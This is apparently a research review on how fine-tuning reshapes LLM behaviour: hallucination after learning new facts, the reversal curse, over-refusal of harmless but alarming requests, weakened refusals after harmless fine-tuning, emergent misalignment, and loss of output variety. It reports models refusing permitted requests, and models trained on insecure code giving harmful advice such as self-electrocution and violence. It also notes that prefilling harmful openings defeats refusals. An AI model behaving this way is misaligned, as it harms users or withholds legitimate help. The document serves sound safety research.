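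### New facts and lost facts

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it give wrong answers about facts it previously got right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is. To find out which questions the base model could already answer, they asked each one ten times, each time after a different set of solved examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as *unknown* if none of these answers was right, and as *highly known* if the most likely answer was right all ten times.

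They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer from what it learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At this point, removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, when the model had fitted everything, they had become harmful. A linear formula fits the test accuracy in percent well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

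$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, fitting all of them costs about 4 points.

Accuracy fell much more than average on the facts that the base model knew best. With training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

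Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and recommended stopping training early or filtering out unknown facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which lost 11 to 15 points on highly known facts. Training on known facts alone did not cause this decline.

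They also showed that a model can learn new facts without most of the damage. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on known facts for one epoch and froze a copy. They then trained the model on new facts, penalising it for moving its predictions away from the copy's. It learned almost as many new facts as under ordinary SFT, but lost only 2 points on old ones instead of 15. Penalising changes in the weights worked much less well.

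The harm from new facts depends on their overall share of the training data and on whether the data also contains known facts of the same type. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught models invented biographies with four attributes, such as university and birth year. A few unknown facts about one attribute did little harm while known facts about that attribute stayed in the data, but the same few caused severe errors when the researchers removed the known ones.

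### Guessing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where one place is could affect an answer about who founded an organisation. They take this as evidence that SFT on unknown facts trains the model to give answers that aren't based on its existing knowledge, whatever the subject. Alternatively, particular content may spread, as "vermilion" did. Learning that an unfamiliar town is in Greece would then make "Greece" a more likely answer for other towns.

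One of their own experiments fits both explanations. They replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", which removed both the training in guessing and the new content. Further training then no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered, which stayed at 61.8%. But at the early stopping point the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the whole test right, compared with 43% after ordinary training.

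Kaplan and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing only the names in the new facts. They taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were new to the model, and it learned both completely. A general tendency to guess should do equal damage in both cases, while interference should do more damage with the realistic names.

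With a million new facts, accuracy on known places fell by 39 points for realistic names. For random identifiers it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of identifiers. For 10,000 facts of each kind, the damage followed the similarity between the invented names and real cities inside the base model:

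| Invented name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence against the idea that the model learned a habit it applies to every question. A shortage of storage is also an unlikely explanation, since a million identifiers take up at least as much room as a million names.

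Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the shared-parameter equation. The effect of learning a new fact on an old one is the product of two factors, one that depends on the answers and one that depends on how much the two facts' internal representations overlap. In their model, damage to the old fact grows with the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with it.

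The similarities in the table don't work as direct inputs to that model. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers would have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000. The total for ten thousand realistic names can't exceed 10,000, yet they did more damage. The overlap that matters must therefore be far smaller for identifiers than these similarities, perhaps because much of the 0.45 comes from something that all the representations share. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it only to predict rankings.

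A narrower version of the guessing explanation has not been ruled out either. A model could learn to guess only about places with odd identifiers, which would not affect its answers about Milan. Ruling this out would require examining the wrong answers themselves. Researchers could fine-tune a model on statements that place invented towns with Italian-sounding names in Greece and ones with Japanese-sounding names in Norway. If particular content spreads, the model should start to place Milan in Greece and Osaka in Norway, a pattern that a habit of guessing would not be expected to produce.

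Other results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Dang and colleagues taught unknown facts through one reasoning task and tested variants of it. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variants that reworded the same meaning. Like the result with realistic names, this favors surface similarity over a general habit as the explanation.

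However, they could repair much of the damage by moving a few known facts to the end of training. Accuracy recovered even for attributes that these facts didn't cover. So few examples can't have retaught the other attributes, so the model must have kept that knowledge but stopped using it. Dang and colleagues found that models attended less to the person's name in the question after learning unknown facts, and that known facts restored this attention. If familiar wording triggers the neglect of names, that neglect would be a habit, and it would still spread to similarly worded questions.

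### Facts that do not reverse

A fine-tuned model can also fail to use a fact it was taught in answers where the fact applies. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts about fictional celebrities. Some models saw the name only before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", an example from their data quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). When given the description, these models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

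So training can make vermilion a likely colour for sand without making Daphne Barrington a likely answer to who directed her film. This makes sense if a training step mainly raises the probability of the words the model has to predict. In the priming study, the model had to predict the keyword, and the keyword also became more likely in similar contexts. In the facts about celebrities, the model learned to predict the description after the name, and no training step raised the probability of the name after the description.

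Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found support for this on four sets of reversal tasks. Training methods that work in both directions helped, but only if they made the model predict the name explicitly. The evidence suggested that even the models that succeeded stored the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact they could use in either direction.

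*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order rather than to misunderstanding inverse relations, based on a controlled experiment that separated the two. When training included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the question must also be a valid inverse. Swapping the two halves of "A is B" doesn't always produce a true statement, and a model that swapped them regardless would be making a different mistake.

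Changing the training data can reduce the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the data in a different way and raised the success rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50%.

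Larger models still show a gap, though a smaller one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the direct order and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models compared. The paper concludes that models know the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But when given a list of options, a model can check each name in the forward direction, such as whether Daphne Barrington directed the film, so it can answer correctly without a reverse association.

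The 74% figure is also weak evidence about fine-tuning, because pretraining text presumably states many well-known facts in both orders, whereas a fine-tuning set may state a new fact in only one. The near-zero baseline in Ma and colleagues' experiment shows that the gap can still be large in that case, at least for a small model.

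## Why does narrow training change behaviour on unrelated prompts?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular instruction datasets, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. After one epoch on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score to 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the data lowered this to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 didn't lower it further (22.1%). Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses.

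Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how often two chat models answered harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning on narrower tasks.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |

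The inference account does not easily explain the results in the Llama column. A malicious speaker and a careful one would summarise a dialogue in much the same way, so the summaries are hardly evidence about the speaker's character. They also give no more reason to infer a bad character than the mathematics problems, which did little harm.

### The first few tokens

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". These openings largely determine the rest of the reply. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead started the chat model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

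Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token distributions of chat models and their base models at each token of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins, which they call *shallow safety alignment*.

Changing the probability of an opening changes the probability of every answer that begins with it, as in the shared-prefix calculation for the lookup table. Suppose a model either refuses or begins to comply, and the probability that it begins to comply is 0.015. If fine-tuning raises the logit for complying by 3 relative to the logit for refusing, that probability rises to 0.234. A modest shift at one position can therefore cause a change as large as the one the dialogue summaries caused.

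To test whether the openings matter, Qi and colleagues changed the SFT loss so that it multiplies the gradient at each target token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the target token becomes more likely than it was. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 at $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.89 at $\beta_t = 0.1$, so training can change the later tokens far more than the early ones.

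With this loss, training on the dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to only 3.2%, and its summaries scored 50.1 for quality instead of 51.7. The constraint applied only to openings in the summarisation data, yet it preserved refusals of harmful requests. This is good evidence that training on the openings of harmless answers changes shared weights in a way that makes the openings of refusals less likely.

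Shallow alignment doesn't make the damage inevitable. Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens, but Gemma kept almost all of its refusals. Perhaps its update kernel connects summaries and harmful requests more weakly, though these experiments did not measure that.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety alignment in current models as confined almost entirely to the first few output tokens. With *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general prompts. High divergence at later tokens shows that training changed the model's predictions there, but not that the model would recover after a harmful opening.

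### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. All three models then handled most harmful requests safely, but refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

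Refusals became more likely even for a question about how hurricanes form. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, their computed probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, although the quality of ordinary answers held up. This figure is somewhat too high because it sums the probabilities of a list of phrases that includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so it counts every answer that begins with the longer phrase twice.

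Lu and colleagues use Ren and Sutherland's three-factor decomposition to explain why training on some prompts changes responses to others. For 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless but alarming ones, they approximated the size of the update kernel between prompts at the first response token, then divided it by the size of a prompt's kernel with itself. The ratio between harmful and alarming prompts was large and stayed fairly stable throughout training. This result supports the assumption of stable relative influence more directly than the lower bound that Ren and Sutherland used for language models. But the size of a matrix has no sign, so this measurement alone can't show whether refusals should become more or less likely.

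They therefore changed the kernel and repeated the training. In an extra stage before SFT, they froze the later layers and trained the early and middle layers to give harmful prompts and alarming but harmless prompts different internal representations. This reduced the kernel between the two groups. The table shows results after the same safety training with and without the extra stage. "Harmless" is the share of 1,319 alarming but harmless requests that a model answered, and "harmful" is the share of harmful requests that it handled safely.

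| Model | Harmless, ordinary SFT | Harmless, extra stage | Harmful, ordinary SFT | Harmful, extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

Simply adding the alarming prompts to the SFT data with ordinary answers worked less well, reaching 69%, 53% and 59% on the harmless requests. The extra stage lowered Llama's accuracy on one science test from 56% to 51%.

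This is some of the best causal evidence for the shared-parameter account, because Lu and colleagues changed the supposed cause and kept the later training the same. It doesn't rule out inference altogether. A model that separates the two kinds of request could also infer from the refusals that the speaker objects to harm rather than to the word "kill".

### From insecure code to harmful advice

A model with emergent misalignment volunteers harmful content in reply to innocent questions, which goes beyond a loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published a journal version of their paper in *Nature* in January 2026. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and advocated eradicating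 humanity.

Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each kind of advice. On 168 questions outside the training domain, the three models gave misaligned but coherent answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

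The persona selection model applies the inference account to the Assistant's character. On this model, the insecure code is evidence that the Assistant is malicious or careless. The usual support for this is a control that keeps the code but changes the request. As the inference account predicts, Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same code does not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training prompts explicitly asks for insecure code. Changing training prompts in this way is now used as a remedy, called *inoculation prompting*.

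The rival explanation, here called the similarity account, is that the change spreads to whatever the base model represents similarly to the training data. This account is also consistent with the control result, because a new prompt changes both how surprising the code is and the kernel between the training data and every test question.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a vulnerable line of code to 0.9. The base model gives that line a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request, so fine-tuning must raise its log-odds by 5.1. The base model gives it 0.6 after a request for insecure code, so the increase is 1.8. Suppose also that 30% of the increase carries over to an unrelated question in the first case, but only 20% in the second, because the extra words change the prompt's representation. The effects on the unrelated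 question are then 1.5 and 0.36. The control would remove about three quarters of the effect without any inference about the speaker.

Both explanations depend partly on how much the base model already expects the code. Expected code leaves training little to correct, and it is also weak evidence about who wrote it. The control therefore rules out the idea that insecure code has the same effect in every context, but it doesn't distinguish between the persona and similarity accounts.

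Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states. This favours the persona account, because the bird names and the claim about states have little in common except that someone might have written both in the same century.

### Distance from the training prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make the strongest case for similarity. They tested 12 combinations of six models (14 to 32 billion parameters) and four datasets (one of insecure code and three of bad advice). Their 822 test prompts came from conversations in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept only prompts to which a smaller model, told to be evil, had given a harmful answer.

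One experiment measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts, using one minus the cosine similarity between the starting model's internal activity at the test prompt's last token and its average activity on the training prompts. GPT-5.4 scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Before fine-tuning the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not already getting much more evil answers.

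Li and colleagues calculated the correlation of −0.73 from group averages, after sorting the prompts by distance and putting up to 20 in each group. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If that variation is independent noise around a straight line, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts is enough to produce −0.73 across groups. Li and colleagues also show results from the best layer for each model, although the relationship held in many layers.

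For the three advice datasets, nearer prompts were also more open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for an evil answer. The insecure code dataset didn't have this problem.

Misalignment also depends on the format of the training data. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that the wrong answer became the output of a function, and rewrote insecure code as replies to people seeking advice. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average with the code versions. We would expect this if training spreads to prompts with similar representations, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than like coding prompts. But the comparison has the same weakness as the inoculation control, because changing the format also changes the evidence about the speaker. A programmer who writes a function that returns bad advice hasn't necessarily given anyone that advice.

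In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tested the persona account directly by comparing models trained on insecure code with the same models told to be evil in a system prompt, or shown eight evil answers as examples. On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for the evil instruction and +0.43 for the examples. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona.

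That conclusion is justified if the persona switches on everywhere at once, but it is too strong if the model is a mixture of speakers whose weights depend on the prompt. In that case, training on code may raise the malicious speaker's weight more on prompts that the model represents as similar to coding prompts. The average for the evil instruction also hides wide differences between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. A direct test of conditioning would put the insecure code in the prompt, rather than eight evil answers to general questions.

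Distance also failed to predict the evilness of answers in one of their own tests. When they added a random token to a question or paraphrased it, evilness varied a great deal, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and +0.07. A direction that they fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts had a higher correlation, at 0.33 to 0.75. Fitting it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can't be used to predict the effects before training.

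### Which questions go wrong

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reports a similar result from a different method. The researchers fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each of 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions about harm. They then used linear models to predict each question's alignment score from the Qwen model's internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. The linear models accounted for 20 to 50% of the variance in scores on held-out questions.

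The starting model's representations therefore contain information about which questions will go wrong. But the linear models were trained on scores from other questions after fine-tuning, so they too could be built only after the training run. Zhang and colleagues add that different datasets produced different patterns across questions, whereas the patterns would have been nearly the same if the starting model determined everything.

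They also measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity on training prompts and test prompts. The shifts pointed in similar directions, and were more similar when the two kinds of prompt had overlapped before fine-tuning. This is close to what the shared-parameter equation predicts, although it measures the similarity of shifts in activity rather than the change in an answer's probability.

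One of their datasets complicates the persona account. They collected chemistry questions from Stack Exchange and trained models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated human answer to each. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, as we would expect if the model infers what kind of speaker wrote them. But the highest-rated answers also caused some, which is harder to explain this way because a highly rated chemistry answer is little evidence that its writer is malicious. The model may instead have forgotten some of its earlier training, since forum answers probably differ a lot from what a chat model would have written.

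### Shared attention heads

If different kinds of bad data all strengthen one malicious persona, the resulting models should rely on some of the same internal parts. To look for these parts in their three Qwen models, Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original. They then measured how far this moved the original towards a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

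They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and sampled new answers.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. In another test, the researchers transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the receiving model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. The transferred outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads.

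So the heads contribute to the behaviour and are partly interchangeable. But the generation test used only nine questions. All three datasets also consist of bad advice in the same format, so a circuit for giving bad advice would produce the same result as a circuit for a malicious persona.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that the format of the training data matters. In Olmo, the direction associated with misalignment in the model trained on medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A single direction for evil can't explain these results, although several kinds of bad character could.

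### What counts as misaligned

In the usual test, a model answers eight open questions and another model scores the answers for alignment and coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier findings that the rate of misaligned answers changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers. The standard rule also varies between papers, with Domingues and colleagues counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and Haseeb and Tahir requiring at least 70 for coherence. Li and colleagues use an average evilness score, which had a correlation of only 0.60 with human scores in a sample of 200 answers.

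A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned. If it gives a false answer about medicine, a judge may not be able to tell whether fine-tuning changed its character or damaged its knowledge.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to separate these possibilities. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, and two judges score the answers. It leaves out items from the same domain as the training data and tests capability separately. For 12 of the 13 training datasets, there is a benign control with the same prompts and good answers. The score for each behaviour is

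$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

where $r_b$ and $r_b'$ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 0 to 20% scores 0.20, while a rise from 50% to 70% scores 0.40. This inflates the scores for deception, which had starting rates of 46 to 70%.

Across eight open models, the average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on the capability tests, so part of its score may not reflect misalignment. Qwen3.8's low score may also be an artefact, because LoRA matrices were added to attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset had a single training run.

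The benign controls, fine-tuned on the same prompts, scored close to zero, so the bad answers must cause most of the effect. Harmless data did damage Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in earlier work, but the newer study used different models and trained them for one epoch at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. This gentle training may explain part of the difference.

The controls also show a limit of Li and colleagues' distance. It depends only on the prompts, so a harmful dataset and its benign control are exactly the same distance from every test question. The distance can help predict which prompts will show a change in behaviour, but the training answers determine what that change is. One proposal is that they do so through a persona.

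The standard eight questions missed some of the changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on these questions but a discrimination score of 0.18 on EMERGE. In 68% of cases where two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight questions, their EMERGE scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. This is evidence against explaining every case by one fixed evil character, but a mixture with several bad speakers could produce different profiles.

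### A prediction before training

A test of the persona account has to compare a forecast that uses the speaker's character with one that uses only the similarity of the prompts. A forecast from gradients can't replace the second one, because if a model represents the speaker's character, its gradients already reflect that. The full update kernel, which is computed from those gradients, would therefore predict the right answer whether or not the persona account is correct.

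Li and colleagues may already have the data for a partial test. They scored answers to the same prompts from the fine-tuned models and from the same models told to be evil, but compared each set of scores only with distance from the training prompts. If fine-tuning strengthens a malicious speaker, then among prompts at the same distance, those that get the worst answers under the evil instruction should also get the worst answers after fine-tuning. If only similarity to the training prompts matters, the evil-instruction scores should not help predict the fine-tuned models' scores among those prompts.

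A stronger test would use new training data. Researchers could pair the same insecure code with two requests of similar length and wording. Both would openly ask for vulnerable code, one to show students and the other to plant in a customer's system. Before training, the researchers would check that the base model is about equally likely to produce the code after either request, and that the two sets of prompts are about equally similar to the test questions. They could also use the base model to estimate how much more likely a malicious speaker is than a careful one to comply with each request. If the code's probability and the prompts' similarity are matched, similarity alone predicts about the same amount of misalignment from both datasets. The persona account predicts clearly more from the code meant for the customer's system, because a decent assistant would have refused to write it.

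## Does the training loss itself reduce variety?

Fine-tuned models often give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a question. The SFT loss is a plausible cause, because its one-hot target assigns no probability to alternatives. The training data is another, because most SFT datasets contain only one answer per prompt.

### Varied wording and varied meaning

A model's uncertainty about the next token is usually measured by its *entropy*,

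$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. The average over all positions in a model's sampled answers is its token-level entropy. To measure variety of meaning, researchers sample several answers to one prompt and turn each into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then average the distances between pairs of answers.

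The two measures can diverge because many token choices don't affect the meaning. Suppose a model always gives the same advice in 20 tokens but chooses evenly between two synonyms at ten positions. Its entropy averages 0.35 nats per token, and its 1,024 equally likely answers all mean the same thing. A second model, also answering in 20 tokens, chooses evenly between "Yes" and "No" as its first token and then always continues in the same way. Its entropy averages 0.03 nats per token, but its two possible answers have opposite meanings.

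Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a split between variety in wording and variety in meaning in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every training stage. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between responses fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

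### Variety after fine-tuning

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024), an early controlled study, measured variety in token predictions and in whole answers after each stage of a typical training pipeline, mainly using smaller Pythia models. SFT and the later reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently.

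In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) repeated the test on six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on Alpaca and scored how much its answers to the same prompt overlapped in words and phrases, from 0 to 100. Ordinary SFT increased the overlap in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on short writing prompts, overlap rose from 12.2 to 44.5, while a judge model's quality score rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5.

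Some loss of variety is welcome, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only Olmo 3's correct answers, they estimated that 83% of the narrowing remained on instruction following, about 60% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) report more favourable results in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They compared the base and instruction-tuned releases of three models, using 100 answers to each of 100 prompts on four tasks. The instruction-tuned release had lower entropy per token in every comparison. When writing stories, the base release of Llama-3.1-8B chose among the equivalent of 8.2 equally likely tokens at each position, compared with 3.1 for the instruction-tuned release.

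They then estimated how strongly variety of meaning depends on entropy per token, controlling for task, prompt, model family and length. They measured variety of meaning as an average distance $d$, which ranges from 0 to 1. When entropy rose by one standard deviation, the ratio $d/(1-d)$ doubled in base models but grew by a factor of 7.5 in fine-tuned models (slopes of 0.688 and 2.011 on the regression's logarithmic scale). They conclude that fine-tuned models turn token uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently than base models do.

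The steeper slope means that the tuned models' variety of meaning changes faster with entropy, so it also falls faster when fine-tuning lowers entropy. It doesn't show that the tuned models gave more varied answers. At the same entropy and length, the regression gives them a lower baseline of variety. The two slopes could also come from a single curve that rises steeply at low entropy and then flattens, since the tuned models have lower entropy. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because instruction-tuned releases usually go through preference training too.

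### The one-hot target and the data

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) argues against the ordinary SFT loss, cross-entropy. In the sentence "I like coffee", the last word could sensibly have been "tea", but the one-hot target gives "tea" a probability of zero. The loss keeps falling until "coffee" has all the probability, so training has no natural stopping point.

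Some argue that the loss does not reduce variety, because cross-entropy training reproduces whatever variety the data contain. In Thrampoulidis's example of "doctor" and "lawyer", a model that fits the data gives each word a probability equal to its frequency there. If a quarter of people write "tea", the model should give "tea" a probability of one quarter.

Even a dataset with one answer per prompt can contain variety, because similar prompts may have different answers. A model that hasn't memorised the individual prompts has to spread its probability over those answers. Training for several epochs on the same examples weakens this effect, because the model can then learn which answer belongs to which prompt.

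Olmo 3 provides some evidence for this reply. SFT for the reasoning model used about 2.3 million answers from two other models, and variety of meaning fell by 62% on average across 15 tasks. The developers then made the Instruct version by training that fine-tuned model on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT also used cross-entropy, but it increased variety, to only 38% below the base model's.

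The second dataset also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calls to software, so breadth of sources may not explain the advantage. The advantage didn't last through preference training and reinforcement learning, after which the reasoning model had 38% of the base model's variety and the Instruct version had 34%.

### A loss designed to preserve variety

Li and colleagues propose a different loss called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximization. In its simplest form, each step raises the target's logit and lowers only that of the model's most likely token. Training at that position stops once the target is the most likely token. The version they tested is smoother. In the residual $e_y - p$, the one-hot target minus the model's distribution, it replaces $p$ with a sharpened copy:

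$$\Delta z = \eta\left(e_y - p^{(\beta)}\right), \qquad p^{(\beta)}_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary SFT, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the rule approaches the simplest form. The experiments used $\beta = 0.7$. The sharpened copy gives unlikely tokens even less probability, so each step lowers their logits less than ordinary SFT would. The upward push on the target's logit also shrinks sooner as the target becomes likely. With two possible tokens and a target probability of 0.9, the push is 0.04, compared with 0.10 in ordinary SFT.

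Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as a cross-entropy loss computed after dividing the logits by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.7$, GEM in effect trains the model for use at a temperature of 0.7, so sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a flatter distribution. If training ran to completion, an ordinary SFT model sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, would give the same probabilities as GEM at a temperature of 1. They argue that real fine-tuning stops too early for the two models to match, but the equivalence still makes ordinary SFT sampled at 1.43 an essential baseline for GEM.

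The equivalence also shows that when a context has only one target in the data, GEM's loss is still lowest when that target has a probability of 1. At $\beta = 0.7$, GEM slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

### Success over many attempts

Variety is useful when a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. For such tasks, researchers report *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If fine-tuning produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, pass@1 doubles but pass@16 falls to 60%.

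*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports this pattern in models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. As pass@1 improved during SFT, pass@k fell rapidly, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore it.

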